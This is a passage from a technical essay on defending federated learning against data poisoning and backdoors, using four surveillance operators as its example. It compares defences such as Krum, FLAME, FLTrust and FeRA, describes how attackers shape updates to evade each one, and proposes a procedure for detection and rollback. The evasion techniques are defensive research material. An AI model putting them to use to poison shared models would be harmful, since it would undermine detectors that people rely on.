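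Adding a fifth operator would meet Krum's minimum number of clients but probably not its other conditions. Krum's proof assumes that honest updates come from the same distribution and vary little. With five clients, one of them an attacker, the typical distance of an honest update from the average honest update must be less than about 24% of that average's length. Agencies with very different cameras are unlikely to produce updates that similar.

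Splitting each of the four operators into two clients does not solve the problem either. The dishonest operator would then control two of the eight clients, which is within the allowed number, but the limit on variation would tighten to about 16%.

Later proofs cover smaller groups. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives a guarantee for a slightly modified version of Krum whenever fewer than half the clients are dishonest, so four clients can tolerate one attacker. But the guarantee is loose. By the formula in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), the chosen update in this case could lie up to three times as far from the honest average as honest updates typically do. This leaves an attacker more room when the operators differ more. Because Krum chooses a single update, the shared model also learns from only one agency's footage in each round.

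### Looking for clients that resemble each other

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, a defense against sybils, which are several false clients run by one attacker. The server compares the directions of clients' updates, including those from past rounds. It treats similarity as a sign of attack and reduces the influence of clients whose updates keep pointing in the same direction as each other.

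In an experiment without this defence, ten honest clients each held images of a different digit, and dishonest clients labelled ones as sevens. The model misclassified 35.9% of ones as sevens with one dishonest client and 96.2% with two, because the two outweighed the only honest client with images of ones. Attackers could similarly outweigh the only operator with night cameras.

FoolsGold reduces the influence of participants whose updates resemble each other, so it does little against a dishonest agency acting alone. If two honest operators film similar streets, the server might reduce their influence and leave the attacker's intact.

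Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, look for outliers instead and combine several methods:

1. The server measures the angle between every pair of client models and looks for a cluster containing more than half the clients. With four clients, the cluster needs at least three. The server rejects any model outside it.
2. It calculates the median length of all the updates, including rejected ones, and clips the accepted updates to that length.
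3. It averages the accepted models with equal weights.
4. It adds random noise to every weight.

In tests on images, word prediction and network traffic, FLAME removed backdoors with a negligible loss of accuracy. It assumes that most clients are honest, which is true of the four operators, but the honest operators' updates may not all fall in the cluster that FLAME keeps. A careful attacker's update might resemble those of the two daytime operators more closely than the honest night operator's does. FLAME would then reject the night operator's update, and the attacker's weight would rise from a quarter to a third.

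The noise offers less certainty than the accompanying proof suggests. FLAME sets its standard deviation to

$$\sigma=\frac{S}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

where $S$ is the clipping limit. The values $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ come from differential privacy, a method of hiding any one person's effect on a result, and smaller values give stronger protection. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, $\sigma$ is about $3.1S$. In a network with 500,000 weights, the noise would be about 2,200 times as long as the longest permitted update and would ruin the model. Usable noise therefore has to be far weaker, and the formal guarantee weakens with it. The proof also covers only linear models, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

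DeepSight estimates what kind of data each client trained on. It groups clients using measures of their models' behaviour and updates (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025, *Defending the Edge*). One measure compares the models' outputs on random inputs. An anomaly detector may give only one score, which probably reveals less about a client's data than the outputs of a classifier with many classes.

CLIP-Fed, from *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), simplifies the models before clustering them, because distances between very long lists of weights are unreliable. Like FLAME, it keeps a cluster of at least half the clients, and the paper acknowledges that some malicious models may remain in it. CLIP-Fed weights the accepted models by data size, so an attacker in the cluster could gain influence by overstating its number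 of videos.

### Trusted footage, cross-checks and certificates

The server can also compare clients with data it trusts. In FLTrust, it trains on a small set of its own to produce a reference update $\Delta w_0$. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, with negative values set to zero:

$$t_k=\max\big(0,\cos(\Delta w_k,\Delta w_0)\big)$$

The server rescales all updates to the length of the reference and averages them in proportion to their trust scores.

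The server's trusted set needs correctly labelled assaults from every important scene condition. Suppose its videos were all filmed by day. Two daytime operators might score 0.6 and 0.5, an attacker who behaves normally on daytime footage 0.4, and an honest night operator 0.1. The attacker would then get 25% of the weight and the night operator 6%. Obioma and colleagues warn that even with such a varied trusted set, an attacker can shape its update to resemble the reference while keeping the backdoor.

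FeRA, a defence by Obioma and colleagues, needs only 64 trusted examples, which do not have to resemble the clients' data. The server runs each client's model on these examples and measures how much the model's internal features vary. Obioma and colleagues argue that a malicious model's features vary unusually little because a backdoor has to work reliably for many rounds. One filter flags clients with low variation whose updates also resemble each other, and another flags oversized updates. In tests on six datasets with nine attacks, backdoors worked only about 1.67% of the time on average when clients held different kinds of data. A lone attacker that sends an update of modest size might avoid both filters, because no other attacker's update would resemble it.

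In CrowdGuard, clients check each other's models on their own data and vote on which ones to reject. The checks can therefore use private footage that the server never sees, and they run inside protected hardware so that no client can copy another's model. But if only one honest client has night footage, only that client can detect a low-light backdoor, and the others may outvote it. Letting a single objection block a model would solve this, but would also let a dishonest client block honest clients' models. A single objection could instead trigger an outside review.

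CRFL offers a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that an attack below a calculated size cannot change a particular prediction. The server clips the combined model and adds noise in each round. When the model is in use, several noisy copies vote on each input. An operator with a quarter or more of the total weight could easily mount an attack too large for the certificate to cover. The noise may also make a detector less accurate on dark footage, where it already makes more mistakes.

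Attackers can also design attacks to evade these defences. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) reports that an attack made of many small, ordinary-looking updates evaded ten such defences.

### When the server cannot see individual updates

Secure aggregation conflicts with most of these methods because it hides individual updates from the server. Suppose one client's update is 0.1, another's is 0.9, and the two share a secret number, 7. The first client adds 7 and sends 7.1, while the second subtracts 7 and sends −6.1. The server adds these and gets the correct total of 1.0, but it cannot determine which client's update was larger. Two updates of 0.5 would give the same total.

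| Defence | Works if the server sees only the total? | Data used in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Only if clients can prove the length of their updates | Handwriting, text |
| Median, trimmed mean | No | Handwriting |
| Krum | No | The 2017 paper is mainly a proof |
| FoolsGold | No | Handwriting, faces, network records, reviews |
| FLAME | Only with additional encrypted computation | Images, text, network traffic |
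| DeepSight | No | Images, text, network traffic |
| CLIP-Fed | No | No known video test |
| FLTrust | No | Images, phone sensor data |
| FeRA | No | Six datasets, no known video test |
| CrowdGuard | No, but protected hardware can keep the models private | Images |
| CRFL | Yes | Images, loan records |

Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs, which let a client prove that the norm of its update is within a limit without revealing the update. In 2019, they considered efficient range proofs an open research problem. A range proof also covers only the norm, and an update within the limit can still carry a backdoor.

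FLAME proposes secure multi-party computation, in which several machines calculate the clusters together without any of them seeing a complete update. This protects privacy better but requires more computation, and the operators have to trust that the machines are not colluding. Protected hardware is probably simpler, but its security depends on the manufacturer.

The server could also combine the four operators' updates in two pairs and compare the totals, but a suspicious total would implicate an honest operator along with the attacker. For a group this small, it may be best for an independent body to run the server and see individual updates, under a contract that limits who can access them and how long they are kept.

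### A procedure for the four operators

None of these rules can reliably distinguish an attacker from an honest operator with unusual cameras, so the operators also need procedures for checking what an update does to the model and for undoing it.

The organisations running federated training could start by vetting applicants. Each applicant would prove its identity, name the people who can change its labels, and let outside reviewers relabel a sample of its videos. These checks keep out sybils (fake participants controlled by one attacker) and catch some careless labelling. They also take time and expose some private footage, and an applicant that passes may still hire a dishonest employee later.

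The next step is to limit each operator's weight. Under a 30% cap, the weights of the four operators change as follows, if the server shares the excess among the others by size:

| Operator's videos | Weighted by size | Capped at 30% | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 582 | 38% | 30% | 25% |
| 441 | 29% | 30% | 25% |
| 349 | 23% | 28% | 25% |
| 148 | 10% | 12% | 25% |

A cap on each operator's weight reduces the harm that the largest operator can do. But one operator will always have at least 25% of the weight, and equal weights give a dishonest small operator much more influence. The server should also clip updates, since an operator could otherwise get around the cap by scaling up its update. Clipping has little effect on honest training if the server sets the limit from the lengths of past honest updates, but a tight limit may slow learning from unusual footage.

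In each round, the server would then test the combined model separately on each scene condition, using the kind of test set described earlier. If it sees individual updates, it can also leave out one operator's update at a time and test the resulting models. Suppose the combined model misses 18 of 40 low-light assaults. If it misses 11 without the transport authority's update, but between 17 and 20 when any other single update is left out, the authority's update is the likely cause. Unlike trimming, this test can distinguish a large update that helps the model in the dark from one that harms it.

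Such clear results will be rare, because one round usually changes the model only slightly. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a server that tests five conditions in each of 1,000 rounds will raise about 250 false alarms. Averaging the results over ten rounds and acting only on repeated warnings reduces false alarms but delays the response. An attacker who learns the test results can adjust its updates to pass, so the server should hide the results from clients and reserve a separate test set for the final model.

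Leaving out one operator at a time does not work with secure aggregation, because anyone who knows the total of all four updates and the total of three can subtract to find the missing update.

Checkpoints, copies of the model from earlier rounds, let the operators undo an attack. A network with 500,000 weights takes up about 2 megabytes, so keeping the shared model and all four updates from each of 1,000 rounds would take about 10 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. But anyone who steals the archive could study the individual updates for information about the footage. Storing only the shared models is safer for privacy but makes it harder to find out who caused a problem.

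If the operators find a backdoor, they can return their detectors to an earlier model before investigating. This is quick, but they need to know how far back to go. They can run the low-light test on the saved models to see when the miss rate began to rise, then choose a model from well before that point, because an attack that starts weakly may have begun before the rise was visible. If an attack began in round 50 and they find it in round 400, going back far enough also discards about 350 rounds of the honest operators' training. The safest choice is a model from before the suspected operator joined, if one is available.

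The operators then have to decide whether to retrain the model or try to remove one client's influence from it. Retraining from scratch without that client is more dependable. It takes little computation for a small scoring network, but all the remaining operators have to take part again, and they lose the removed operator's footage. If outside reviewers can correct the footage's labels, the remaining operators could include it again without letting the removed operator send updates.

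Federated unlearning tries to remove a client's influence without retraining the model from scratch. The simplest method subtracts that client's past updates from the shared model. But honest clients have since trained on a model that contained those updates, so the attack has partly shaped their updates too. Suppose a weight should be 0, the attacker raises it to 0.2, and honest training then lowers it to 0.1. Subtracting the attacker's 0.2 leaves −0.1 instead of 0. Further training by honest clients may fix this, and unlearning can be much faster than retraining a large model. For a small scoring network, the time saved is unlikely to justify the uncertain result.

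Whichever method they choose, the operators should run the full set of tests before installing the repaired model at all four sites. They should also check for missed assaults in a sample of any dark footage that the old model classified as normal before they train on that footage.
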